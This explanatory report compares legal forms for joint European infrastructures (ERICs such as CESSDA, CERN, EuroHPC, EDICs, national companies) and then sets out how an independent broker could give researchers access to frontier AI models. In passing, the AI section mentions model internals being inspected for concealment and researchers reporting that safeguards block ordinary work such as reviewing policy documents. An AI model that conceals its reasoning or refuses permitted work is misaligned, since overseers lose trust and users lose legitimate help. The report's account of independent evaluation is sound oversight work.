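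The government also left the role of the EU's Court of Justice unchanged, which was politically delicate so soon after the referendum. Perry argued that the Court would rule only on whether a member was meeting its obligations under an ERIC's statutes, and that this did not affect British sovereignty. Research Professional News reported that Chris Skidmore, then science minister, promised in March 2019 that the United Kingdom would meet the obligations of membership however it left the EU.

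The United Kingdom left the EU in January 2020, and EU law continued to apply to it until the end of that year. It was then outside Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, for three years, until it became associated on 1 January 2024. A country does not need to be associated to be a member of an ERIC. The regulation requires the Assembly's approval when a third country joins, but the United Kingdom was already a member of CESSDA. CESSDA does not seem to have published a separate vote on the country's new status, so the simplest explanation is that the other members let it stay on the same terms.

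British institutions lost their normal route to EU project grants. The Economic and Social Research Council, a British public funder, guaranteed the money for the European Social Survey on the government's behalf.

Chi Onwurah, speaking for the opposition in the 2018 debate, warned that it would be naive to expect the United Kingdom's position in the EU programmes to have no effect on which ERICs it joined. Her warning proved too pessimistic about the memberships the country already had, but she may have been right about new ones. The country has since joined four more ERICs, in Holocaust research, heritage science, radio astronomy and river and sea systems, according to UKRO's *UK joins cutting edge European Research Infrastructure Consortia*, and it is unclear whether the gap delayed any of them.

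### The seat that stayed in London

Hosting an ERIC was a harder problem than belonging to one, because only an EU state or an associated country can host one. The United Kingdom hosted two: the European Social Survey, at City, University of London, and Instruct, a structural biology network based in Oxford. Angela Eagle, a Labour MP, asked Perry whether they might have to move. Perry acknowledged that third countries could not host and said that the government hoped for some special status.

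The European Social Survey's statutes said its seat would be in Norway if the United Kingdom became "a third country within the meaning of" the regulation. The regulation uses "third country" for any state outside the EU, including associated countries. On a literal reading, the seat should have moved as soon as the United Kingdom left the EU, whether or not it was associated.

The seat did not move, and the university announced a new hosting agreement in August 2021, when the United Kingdom was not associated to Horizon Europe (City, University of London's *New deal underlines the University’s commitment to collaborative European research* (2021)). In August 2023 the European Commission still listed the United Kingdom among the associated countries that hosted an ERIC, although its association did not take effect until four months later.

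The Commission's definition of an associated country may explain this. It covers any country that contributes under an international agreement to "all or part" of the EU's research programmes. The United Kingdom was still paying its share of the previous programme, Horizon 2020, under the withdrawal agreement, so the Commission could argue that the country had never stopped being associated. City, University of London took a narrower view, writing in *City renews agreement with European Social Survey* that hosts had to be EU states or associated to Horizon Europe. On that view, the survey had no lawful host for three years.

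Nobody seems to have tested the point in court. The United Kingdom is now associated, and the survey will stay in London until at least 2029. Its director, Rory Fitzgerald, welcomed the outcome after "years of post-Brexit uncertainty". An ERIC can evidently survive a period when its host's legal status is unclear, as long as the Commission and the other members want the arrangement to last. An ERIC whose members were already in dispute could not count on the same tolerance.

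### What a seat outside the EU changes

CESSDA's seat has always been in Norway, outside the EU, so Norwegian law applies to matters that EU law doesn't cover, and the court in Bergen hears claims by outsiders, such as an unpaid supplier. For most purposes, though, the hub operates much as it would in an EU country such as Sweden or Denmark.

The Council of the European Union's *ERIC Regulation Amendment 2013* (2013) lets a majority of the EU members of an ERIC hosted in the EU veto statute changes, but CESSDA's 17 EU members have no such veto.

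EU states would rarely need this protection. If all 22 countries vote, the 15 votes needed must include at least ten EU states, which is a majority of the 17. The protection matters only when attendance is low. If 17 countries attend, 12 votes are enough, and five of those could come from outside the EU. Seven EU states could then help change the statutes while the other ten opposed the change or stayed away. With an EU host, at least nine EU states would have to agree. The Commission could still block the change.

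### If Norway stopped hosting

Norway could stop being the host if it left CESSDA, which takes six months' notice, or if it lost the right to host by ceasing to be an associated country. The second could happen without a dispute with CESSDA, because Norway has to join each new EU research programme to stay associated, and the next one is due to start in 2028. Neither looks likely, since Norway has been a reliable participant, but the British case shows how a dispute about something else can leave a host's status in doubt.

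The seat in Bergen is an essential element of the statutes, which name no alternative, so moving it would require a two-thirds vote and a new Commission decision. The new host country would presumably have to give its own declaration on tax. If that country were prepared, the move could take much less time than the 26 months that CESSDA's first application took, but completing it in six months would be very difficult.

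Staff would also be affected, because their contracts are under Norwegian law and some would not want to move. A new host might not offer a special contribution like Norway's, but the hub's reserves would give the Assembly time to adjust the fees.

The data would be in little danger because the hub holds none. The national archives would keep their files and go on serving users while someone else took over the catalogue software and the thesaurus. The European Social Survey owns the data it collects, and its statutes require the director to deposit them safely with a third party if the ERIC closes. An organisation that held the only copy of something valuable would need a similar clause.

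Other parts of the survey's arrangements would be worth copying. Its assembly reviews the host country every four years and decides on the headquarters a year before each agreement expires. CESSDA could also name a fallback country in its statutes, as the survey does, but the clause should make clear whether an associated country counts as a third country. The fallback country should also agree in advance what it would pay. Britain pays €408,000 a year to host the survey in London, about 14 per cent of the survey's budget, and the statutes do not commit Norway to matching it.

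At least one ERIC has moved its seat to another country. SHARE, the ageing survey that became the first ERIC, moved its seat from the Netherlands to Germany. Both are EU countries, so the move raised no question about the new host's eligibility.

### Winding up

If no country took over, the Assembly could wind up CESSDA ERIC with as few as 12 votes at a poorly attended meeting. The European Social Survey requires a three-quarters majority, but a third of its members make a quorum, so in theory eight of its 28 members could close it at a meeting of ten.

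CESSDA would have to notify the Commission within ten days of the vote and then pay its debts. Anything left would go to the members in proportion to their total contributions. Norway paid about 40 per cent of contributions in 2016. If it has paid the same share overall, it would be due roughly €950,000 of the retained earnings held at the end of 2025. Former members such as Denmark and Serbia would apparently receive nothing, because the statutes mention only members.

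After the accounts are closed, CESSDA would notify the Commission again, and the ERIC would cease to exist on the day the Commission published a notice in the Official Journal. No ERIC seems to have gone through this, so the time and cost of a closure are unknown.

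## How does an ERIC compare with a treaty organisation, a joint undertaking, an EDIC and a private company?

States that want to run something together have several alternatives to an ERIC. They can sign a treaty, as twelve states did to found CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. They can have the EU create a joint undertaking, in which the EU is a member and pays a large share. Since 2023, EU states have also been able to set up a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal form for joint digital projects that copies many of the ERIC's rules. Or they can register a company, association or foundation under one country's law, as Norway did with CESSDA AS in 2013.

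### CERN, founded by treaty

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for science and culture, brought European governments together in Paris in December 1951 to discuss a joint laboratory. Two months later, eleven countries signed a short provisional agreement that set up a temporary council with money to spend. The council chose Geneva as the site in October 1952. Twelve states signed the CERN Convention on 1 July 1953, and it took effect on 29 September 1954, after enough of them had ratified it. Builders had started work on the site four months earlier.

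Only states can be members, and existing members must agree unanimously to admit a new one. The Convention does not limit membership to Europe, and Israel joined in 2014. Each state has one vote in the Council, which takes most decisions by simple majority. Members pay according to national income, on a scale that the Council revises every three years. A state that falls too far behind on payments loses its vote.

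The Convention gives CERN legal personality in all the member states but leaves its privileges to separate agreements. Switzerland, as host, signed one in 1955, and a 2004 protocol set common rules for the member states that join the protocol. National courts generally cannot hear claims about CERN's official activities, and an international tribunal handles disputes with staff. An ERIC has no such immunity. However, an ERIC's members normally risk only their contributions, whereas CERN's members would have to cover any deficit if they closed it.

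A state could not leave CERN in the first seven years. A state that gives notice now remains a member until the end of the following financial year, so it pays for another one to two years. Spain left in 1969 and returned in 1983.

### EuroHPC, a joint undertaking

EuroHPC buys and runs supercomputers for European users. Seven countries signed a declaration of intent in March 2017, the Commission proposed a regulation in January 2018, and the Council of the European Union adopted it that September. The Commission then ran EuroHPC for two years, until EuroHPC could manage its own budget and staff in September 2020. The Council replaced the founding regulation in 2021 and has amended it since.

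Under the 2021 regulation, the members are the EU, the participating states and a few private associations that represent companies and researchers in the field. A company can take part through its association but cannot become a member. Only the EU and the states sit on the Governing Board. For general decisions, the EU holds half the votes and the states share the other half equally. These decisions need three-quarters of all votes, so the EU can block them, as can the states if enough of them agree. For decisions about a particular machine, votes are roughly proportional to financial contributions.

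In 2021 the EU promised the EuroHPC joint undertaking up to about €3.1 billion, which the participating states were to match. Few national budgets could cover these costs alone. A high-end supercomputer costs between €150 million and €500 million, according to the European Commission's *Progress report on multi-country projects* (2025), and EuroHPC had bought nine machines of various sizes by 2025. In 2024 it also took on the task of developing "AI factories", centres that help companies and researchers build AI on those machines.

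Companies can contribute large sums to a joint undertaking. Three industry associations have committed at least €2.5 billion to the one for computer chips, the European Commission reported, alongside up to €4.2 billion from the EU and a matching amount from the states.

EuroHPC has the same privileges as other EU bodies, including tax exemptions and protected premises, and its staff work under EU employment rules. Its members are liable for its debts only up to what they have already paid towards its running costs. A member can leave with six months' notice but must honour commitments made before then.

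### Why the EU added the EDIC

An ERIC must mainly run a research infrastructure, and it may engage in only limited economic activity. Many of the EU's digital plans involve public services or industry instead, such as cross-border 5G networks, shared blockchain services and computer systems that let one country's offices use another's records. The Commission proposed the EDIC in September 2021, in its *Proposal for a Decision of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), and the Parliament and the Council adopted it 15 months later. According to a Commission press release reposted by wired-gov, the EDIC was meant to make it easier for states to invest together in digital infrastructure.

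The legislators did not explain in the law why the ERIC was not enough, and they kept it on the list of forms that a digital project may use. The most likely reason is the limit on an ERIC's purpose. The European Parliament and Council's *Decision (EU) 2022/2481* (2022) rests on the EU's powers over industry, not research, and does not require an EDIC to be non-economic. It also lets states combine national money with EU grants and private contributions.

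An EDIC is set up in much the same way as an ERIC and has similar limits on members' liability, but only EU states can apply and at least three of them must take part. Each state that joins as a member has to contribute, in cash or in kind, and a state that contributes nothing can only be an observer. The statutes set each member's votes and the terms on which it can leave.

Several rules differ from those for an ERIC:

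- Companies and other private bodies can be members if the statutes allow it, but the EU states must keep a majority of the votes however much the others pay.
- The seat must be in an EU country. Norway could host CESSDA as an ERIC but could not host an EDIC.
- A non-EU country can take part only if it is associated with an EU programme that supports digital change and its participation is necessary to meet the EU's digital goals.
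- Disputes among members go to whichever court the host country's law designates, while the EU's Court of Justice hears such disputes for an ERIC.
- The assembly must publish its decisions within 15 days. CESSDA publishes a yearly summary of its main ones.

ALT-EDIC, the EDIC for language technologies, collects language data and supports AI models for Europe's languages. Ten states applied to set it up on 5 December 2023 and Greece joined them in January, according to *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2024/458* (2024). The Commission adopted the decision on 1 February 2024, 58 days after the application. ALT-EDIC's seat is in Villers-Cotterêts, north-east of Paris.

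France recognised ALT-EDIC as an international body, so the EDIC can buy goods and services above €300 free of VAT if they are only for its official, non-economic work. Its statutes extend this relief to purchases that members make for the EDIC's exclusive use. ERICs have long asked for similar relief on contributions in kind. But EDICs and ERICs rely on the same articles of the VAT directive, so tax offices may apply the same narrow reading to both.

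### The Commission's seat at the table

The EU does not have to join an ERIC, and the Commission has no automatic place in its assembly. In an EDIC, the Commission always belongs to the assembly and takes part in its discussions, but has no vote. It can veto only decisions about activities financed by centrally managed EU programmes. The Commission has the same powers over changes to the statutes of an EDIC as it has for an ERIC.

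The Commission's veto can cover much of an EDIC's work, although it looks narrow. For example, ALT-EDIC runs or takes part in four large projects under the Digital Europe Programme, the EU's main fund for digital technology. Their combined cost is about €91 million, according to European Commission slides (2025). The largest two, at €40 million each, adapt existing language models and develop open ones. The Commission can veto the assembly's decisions on these projects, but not its decisions on other matters, such as whom to admit or whom to appoint as director.

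The Commission also advises on which legal form to choose, helps states find partners and decides whether to set up the EDIC. It has used two EDICs to hand over systems it built. The consortium for blockchain services, EUROPEUM-EDIC, took over a European network by the end of March 2026. ALT-EDIC is due to take over a platform for trading and sharing language data in early 2027, according to the European Commission's *Progress report on multi-country projects* (2026).

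The Commission can repeal an ERIC's founding decision after a serious breach, but the 2022 law gives it no such power over EDICs.

### How EDICs have fared

At least seven EDICs existed by the end of November 2026. The Commission founded the first three in 2024, for language technologies, digital models of cities, and blockchain services. It added one for open-source software in October 2025 and one for public administration that December. InfoCom's *Στην Αθήνα η έδρα του CSC-EDIC για τις δεξιότητες κυβερνοασφάλειας* (2026) reports that the Commission set up a consortium for cybersecurity skills in Athens in mid-2026, with five founding countries and €3.1 million of EU money. InfoEUROPA's *Decisión Consorcio de Infraestructuras Digitales Europeas para la Educación* (2026) records the decision of 3 November that founded an education consortium, which eight countries launched later that month.

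Countries have been willing to join EDICs. By May 2026, ALT-EDIC had grown from 11 states to 17, plus the Belgian region of Flanders. Nine other EU states and Iceland were observers. The consortium for city models grew to 15 states. None of the five EDICs that existed by then listed a company as a member, although the law allows it.

EDICs have been slower to start work. ALT-EDIC became fully operational, with a director and staff, only in January 2025. The city consortium held its first assembly ten months after it was founded and appointed a director after 21 months, in November 2025. EUROPEUM-EDIC's director started 17 months after the consortium was founded. The Commission has since offered €1 million for a hub to give EDICs legal and practical help, according to a grant listing on fundsforNGOs.

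National law caused delays too. Greece hosts IMPACTS-EDIC, the consortium for public administration, but the Greek parliament did not pass a law on its operation until 26 November 2026, almost a year after the Commission's decision. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Greece Leads EU Push For Shared Digital Public Services* (2026) reports that the first project, worth €12 million, will start in January 2027. The EU pays half, and the partners provide the rest in cash and in kind.

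Several other groups of countries have not reached the decision stage. The Netherlands, Finland and Germany notified the Commission of a plan for a mobility and logistics EDIC in June 2023. Eleven states were interested in 2025, but by June 2026 the core group had shrunk to six, the expected host had changed from the Netherlands to Germany, and nobody had submitted a formal application. A consortium for genetic data also began preparing in 2023 and spent years on complex data protection questions.

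Funding after 2026 is another concern, because nearly half of the public budget in EU states' digital plans ends by then, according to Europalov's *Digital Decade*, a summary of the Commission's June 2026 report. The Commission urged governments to secure further funding and expand successful EDICs. EDICs are too new for anyone to know whether their members will keep paying when EU grants run out.

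### Bodies under national law

In March 2021, ministers from 27 European countries signed a declaration on better conditions for start-ups. By December they had a legal body to carry it out, the Europe Startup Nations Alliance (ESNA), under Portuguese law. It received €8.5 million for its first four years, and 21 of the 27 countries have finished joining. Ukraine joined without a vote in 2024.

The founders of a private body set up under national law decide in its statutes who may join, how members vote and how they leave. The host country's law limits their choices, but no EU rule sets these terms. A company can admit other companies and allocate votes by shareholding. An association usually gives each member one vote but can choose otherwise. A foundation may have no members at all, only a board. Members of a company normally risk only what they have invested or promised, but the company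 has no immunity and gets tax relief only if national law provides it.

The Square Kilometre Array, a radio telescope project with sites in South Africa and Australia, has members on several continents. In late 2011 its partners set up a British non-profit company to design the telescope, with ministries, research councils and institutes as members. They began negotiating a treaty in 2015, and seven countries, including China, Australia and South Africa, signed it in March 2019. The treaty took effect in January 2021, and the treaty organisation then took over from the company.

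ESNA also wants to change its form, and at the end of 2024 it won a €1 million EU grant to expand and prepare for conversion into an EDIC. EBRAINS, a brain research infrastructure, has so far relied mainly on two EU grants of €38 million and €32 million. It is also looking for states to found an EDIC, and would then combine their contributions with grants, membership fees and income from industry. Counting CESSDA's own company, that makes four bodies under national law that have converted or plan to, although bodies content with their form attract less attention.

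A national company can also be permanent if the states back it with a treaty. European XFEL, an X-ray laser near Hamburg, is a German limited company, but its partner countries signed a convention in 2009 on building and running it.

### The five forms side by side

The table shows the general rule for each form, with CESSDA, CERN and EuroHPC as examples.

| | ERIC | Treaty organisation | Joint undertaking | EDIC | Body under national law |
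|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How it is founded | Commission decision, after states apply | Treaty that each state ratifies | Council regulation, after a Commission proposal | Commission decision, after states apply | Registration in one country |
| Members | States and intergovernmental organisations | Usually only states | The EU, states and private members | EU states, plus others if the statutes allow | Whoever the founders admit |
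| Companies | Cannot join | Cannot join CERN | Join EuroHPC through associations, without a board vote | Can join, but states keep the majority | Can join |
| Countries outside Europe | Can join with the assembly's approval | Can join CERN by unanimous vote | Only if associated with an EU programme | Only if associated with an EU digital programme and necessary | Can join |
| Votes | Set by statutes; one per country in CESSDA | One per country in CERN | Half for the EU in most EuroHPC decisions | Set by statutes | Set by statutes or shares |
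| Who pays | Members | Members, under a treaty duty | The EU, states and private members | Members, often with EU grants | Whoever agrees to |
| Privileges | Tax relief and its own purchasing rules | Tax relief and immunity from most lawsuits | Those of an EU body | Tax relief if the host recognises it | None unless national law grants them |
| Members' liability | Normally limited to contributions | CERN's members cover a deficit on closure | Limited to payments for running costs | Normally limited to contributions | Usually limited in a company |
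| Leaving | Set by statutes; six months' notice in CESSDA after four years | End of the year after notice in CERN | Six months' notice in EuroHPC | Set by statutes | Set by statutes |

### Are the lighter forms faster?

The European Commission lists a "rapid and flexible set-up" among the EDIC's advantages, and the formal stage has been short in some cases. ALT-EDIC's took 58 days from application to decision. According to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2170* (2025), the consortium for open-source software applied on 8 July 2025 and existed by 29 October, 113 days later. CESSDA's application for ERIC status took 26 months.

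Those figures leave out preparation before the application and the delay between foundation and normal operation. The next table includes both where dates are available.

| Body | First dated step by governments | Legal foundation | Months between | Start of normal work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | December 1951, Paris conference | September 1954 | 33 | Building began in May 1954 |
| EuroHPC | March 2017, declaration | September 2018 | 18 | September 2020 |
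| CESSDA ERIC | June 2010, memorandum | June 2017 | 84 | July 2017 |
| IMPACTS-EDIC | May 2023, first notice to the Commission | December 2025 | 31 | First project due January 2027 |
| ESNA | March 2021, declaration | December 2021 | 9 | Not dated |
| Mobility and logistics EDIC | June 2023, first notice to the Commission | None by June 2026 | 36 so far | None |

The governments that founded CERN completed a full treaty in less than half the time that CESSDA's members needed to become an ERIC, but the two cases are very different. CERN's founders wanted an expensive laboratory that none of them could easily afford alone, and a provisional agreement let them hire people and choose a site before ratification. The archives already had a working network and could wait. Norway's lack of a legal basis also delayed CESSDA by several years. The radio telescope's treaty, a more recent example, took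 effect a little over five years after negotiations began.

IMPACTS-EDIC took about as long as CERN to acquire legal personality. Its founders spent 19 months preparing the formal application, and the Commission took another 12 to decide. Including the Greek law and the wait for the first project, the whole process will have taken about three years and eight months. The cybersecurity consortium also missed its target, since its founders expected to start work by the end of 2025 but did not apply until early 2026. The education consortium may have moved faster, since the Commission's June 2026 list of EDICs in preparation did not include it, but its members may have begun talks long before then.

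Speed therefore seems to depend less on the choice between an ERIC and an EDIC than on how quickly the countries agree on money, a host and the rules for using data. A national company is the form most likely to save time, because the founders do not have to wait for an EU institution or a parliament. ESNA's nine months included the time governments took to agree. A company can also operate while its members negotiate something more permanent, as CESSDA and the radio telescope partners found. CESSDA ERIC could start three weeks after the Commission's decision because the company had already hired the staff.

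### What the faster forms give up

The main loss is security of funding. CERN's members have a treaty duty to pay their share, so a government that wants to stop must leave and keep paying through the notice period. The treaty doesn't guarantee a particular amount, because the Council sets the budget. EuroHPC's EU money comes from a multi-year budget, but after 2027 it will depend on the next one. An ERIC's statutes oblige its members to pay, but members can often leave much sooner than CERN's can. Contributions to a company depend on what its members sign, and in CESSDA AS they were voluntary.

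Immunity matters less to most organisations than funding does. A network of data archives is unlikely to face a large lawsuit or a police search. Immunity would matter more to an organisation that holds secret or dangerous material, makes decisions that governments or companies want to overturn, or has a host that might try to seize its property. An ERIC, an EDIC or a national company remains under the host country's courts. Immunity may also leave an outsider with a fair complaint nowhere to take it except the organisation's own procedures.

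The forms also differ in which countries can join. A treaty organisation suits a worldwide membership best, since no country has to accept another region's law or courts. An ERIC can admit countries outside Europe, but they have to accept the jurisdiction of the EU's Court of Justice, and few have joined. An EDIC is the most European of the five, since a non-EU country can join only if it is associated with the right EU programme. Any country can in principle join a private company, but some governments may hesitate to fund a body governed by another country's company law.

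The order is almost reversed for company participation. Companies can be suppliers, users or donors to treaty organisations and ERICs, but not members. An EDIC or a national company can give them a vote, while EuroHPC gives them an advisory role and a shared budget but no seat on its governing board. Whether company membership is an advantage depends on the work. A company that helps to pay for a supercomputer reasonably expects some influence over it, but such influence would be a problem in a body that had to judge the company's own products or decide who could examine them.

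All five forms usually leave governments in charge when governments are the founders. CERN's Convention gives its staff some protection by forbidding them to take instructions from any government. The ERIC regulation and the EDIC law contain no similar rule. The statutes of an ERIC or a company could add one, but the members who pay could later vote to remove it. In a joint undertaking, each national government has less influence because the EU holds so many of the votes, but the Commission has much more. A foundation can be the most independent form if its board appoints its own successors and it has enough money of its own. Without an endowment, it would depend on its donors each year.

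## What would an international broker of access to frontier AI models have to do?

An access broker would act as an intermediary between researchers who want to study a frontier AI model and the company that controls it. It would vet researchers much as an archive vets users of restricted data, but it would also have to persuade companies to give access to their models, because it would not hold them as an archive holds its data. No organisation does all of this yet. Companies run their own access programmes, governments test models themselves, and a few outside organisations have begun to work inside the companies.

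### Why researchers ask for more than the public gets

A company with a closed model keeps the weights (the numbers the model learned in training) on servers it controls, and the public can only send prompts and read the answers. That is enough to study how a chatbot summarises the news, but other questions need more access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the public version's safeguards can hide what the model is able to do, and that usage limits may stop a researcher from repeating a test often enough to get a reliable result. A researcher who has to wait for the public release also cannot warn anyone about a problem beforehand. If the company withdraws a version, nobody can repeat a study on it.

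| Level of access | What it allows | What it helps to find out | The developer's main worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher usage limits | Many more queries, free or at a discount | Whether a result holds up over thousands of trials | Cost, and copying of the model from its answers |
| Earlier or less restricted versions | Tests before release, or without some of the public version's limits | What the model can do, before the company decides how to release it | Misuse, and leaks about unreleased products |
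| Fine-tuning | Further training on the researcher's own data | How easily the model's behaviour changes | Misuse of the altered model |
| Inspection of internals | A view of the model's internal calculations, sometimes of the weights | Why the model gives an answer, and whether it conceals anything | Theft of the model or its design |

Charnock and colleagues call the first two levels "black-box" access, because the researcher sees only the model's inputs and outputs. Fine-tuning and a partial view of the internals are "grey-box" access, and full inspection is "white-box". In January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluators who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

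More access also means more risk. The main study of these risks is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI that drew on 39 experts and had Google's support. It found some risk in every kind of access, and rated the ability to change a model's internals as the most dangerous and the ability to ask questions and read the answers as among the least dangerous.

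Researchers also need time. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations. Evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, had about a week. According to Charnock and colleagues, three weeks or less usually leaves no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

The gap in access between insiders and outsiders may be growing. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from mid-2026, lists five causes: companies do not release their best models, release them late, add safeguards, charge high prices, or keep training tools to themselves. The author expected safeguards to matter little, but several researchers replied that safeguards were already blocking ordinary work, including the review of policy documents. One reply distinguished studying a model from using it to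 speed up other research, and a broker would have to decide whether to serve both purposes. Access for speeding up other research would attract far more applicants, so a broker with limited capacity should probably start with people who study the models.

### The broker's tasks, step by step

Suppose a team at a university in Ljubljana wants to find out whether a model conceals its uncertainty when it answers medical questions in Slovenian. The team needs to see some of the model's internal calculations, which the public cannot see.

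The broker would first receive a proposal in which a team names the model, the level of access and the time it needs, and explains why a lower level or an open model, whose weights anyone can download, would not do. The broker would have to be equally clear about its own terms. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) compared ten schemes that offer academics AI models or computing. Nine set out who could apply, but six did not state how long access would last, and at least five did not state who was liable for its use.

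Next, the broker would check the researchers' identity, employer, funding and conflicts of interest, and whether their computers were secure enough. It would also judge whether the project was sound and whether it could produce dangerous information. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed that companies promise an independent and timely review of research proposals, and not limit research because it may be against their interests. A broker could apply that rule more credibly than a company.

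The researcher's university must agree too. Lavinda won 25 places on an AI company's plan for scientists, but her university's policy required a review even of free tools. She requested a review, received an automatic ticket, and had heard nothing more when she ended her observations 18 days later. This is one researcher's account of one university, but the problem could easily arise elsewhere. The broker could reduce it by agreeing terms with each university once, before any of its researchers applied.

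The broker would then agree terms with the developer on what the team may do, when access ends, what is confidential and what the team may publish. Negotiating these terms afresh for each project would be inefficient. If 50 universities each made a contract with each of six developers, they would need 300 contracts, but if each university and developer made one contract with a broker instead, there would be 56. Charnock and colleagues also expect common standards to save time, because companies have few staff who can arrange secure access.

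After that, the team needs a secure place to work. It is safest to keep the model on the developer's servers and give the researchers a controlled connection, or a supervised room if the material is very sensitive. Hurel and colleagues recommend logged sessions, passwords that expire automatically, and systems that prevent anyone from exporting the weights. Specially protected hardware may eventually let researchers inspect a model without seeing its secrets, but Charnock and colleagues consider such tools too slow and cumbersome for reliable use at scale. Somebody must also supply the computing power, which can be expensive for fine-tuning or inspection.

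The broker would also have to handle the findings. If the team discovered that the model could help someone cause serious harm, the team should tell the developer before publishing. Hurel and colleagues suggest a contract that sets the deadline for doing so in hours. For other results, the usual dispute is over what the developer may remove from a report. The broker could appoint a reviewer to read the full text and decide whether each deletion protects a real secret. The post would be hard to fill, because the reviewer would need the trust of both sides and enough technical knowledge to recognise a weak excuse.

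Finally, the broker would protect the team from legal action. A researcher who tests a model's limits may break the company's terms of use or, in the United States, face a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law. Under the commitments that Longpre and colleagues drafted, a company would not sue anyone who does research in good faith and within its published rules, and would restore accounts it had wrongly suspended. But a company can waive only its own claims. A prosecutor could still bring charges, and a third party whose private data turns up in the model's answers could still sue, so the broker might also need to pay for a legal defence.

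### What already does parts of the job

| Scheme | Who decides on access | Can the developer refuse? | Can outside researchers apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government AI institutes in the UK and US | The developer and the institute, by agreement | Yes | Not as a rule, since the institutes run the tests |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer | Yes | No, the developer chooses the organisations |
| The Commission's powers under the EU AI Act | The Commission | Not without risking a fine | No, but the Commission can appoint experts |
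| Article 40 of the Digital Services Act | A national regulator | It can only ask for changes, on two grounds | Yes, for data from online platforms |
| Public research computing | The public agency | Not relevant, because the award is for computing | Yes |

Government institutes have the longest record of testing unreleased models. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025 (Hurel and colleagues). In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after their release (FedScoop, *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*). Both countries rely on voluntary cooperation, which has been uneven. *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) reports that by June 2024 Anthropic and Google DeepMind had followed through on a 2023 pledge to the British institute, but that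 it was uncertain whether OpenAI had given access before release.

An international network of these institutes first met in November 2024. Its members can compare methods, and the British institute has shared results with its American counterpart. But the network is a forum for governments and does not assign models to researchers. National priorities also change. In 2025 the US government renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and refocused it on national security, including the risks of adversaries' AI systems.

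In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. They also joined Google, Meta, NVIDIA and SpaceXAI in signing a voluntary accord at the White House that includes working with an independent auditor or evaluator (NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026)). Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first partner. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced access for METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

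Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which they can publicly dispute. The third tier, so far used by METR, gives evaluators similar publication rights and access like an employee's. Reuters reported that negotiations over these rights were tense. Two sources in its article *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

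OpenAI is further behind. In October it said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. It had just dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with evaluators (CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026)), which OpenAI disputes.

A METR report of November 2026 shows the value and limits of inside access. From internal data and staff interviews, METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, which no outsider could have established. But Anthropic redacted much of the report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said that publishing the details would have helped others go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development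 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). The work for this report began before the embedded scheme and is separate from it.

The Commission has stronger powers than any of these evaluators. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model to check whether the provider complies with the law or to investigate risks on a European scale. It can demand access through a technical interface or other means, including the source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are too new to have much of a record, and they exist for enforcement, so the team in Ljubljana could not use them to answer a question of its own.

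Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, comes much closer to what a broker would do. It covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which checks that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can protect the data. The regulator in the country where the platform is established then requests the data. The platform has 15 days to ask for a change, which it can do only if it does not have the data or if access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information. It must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides whether to change the request.

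Researchers have been able to apply for non-public data in this way since October 2025, so it is too early to judge the procedure. In December 2025 the Commission fined the platform X €120 million, partly for failing to meet a related duty to give researchers access to public data. Article 40 does not cover AI models as such, but it solves a problem that a broker would face, by letting the company object without letting it decide.

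Public computing schemes help researchers who can work with open models. In the United States, the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives academics computing time, and in Europe, researchers can apply to EuroHPC for time on its supercomputers. The public body decides who gets time, and researchers can inspect or alter an open model without asking its developer. But an award does not oblige any company to open a closed model. Lavinda also found that seven of the ten schemes she studied, most of them run by companies, reported nothing about how people used the access or what came of it, so their effect is hard to measure.

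### The case for an independent broker

The idea goes back at least to *Structured access* (Shevlane, 2022), which suggested exploring a central hub through which many developers could offer controlled access to their models. Later writers have mostly argued for parts of the idea.

The main argument is that companies should not choose who examines them. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a report for the Mozilla Foundation, describes developers as gatekeepers who often favour research that fits their priorities. The evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI invite are qualified, but the companies still pick them. Money can also complicate the relationship. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business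 with the companies they assess (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*).

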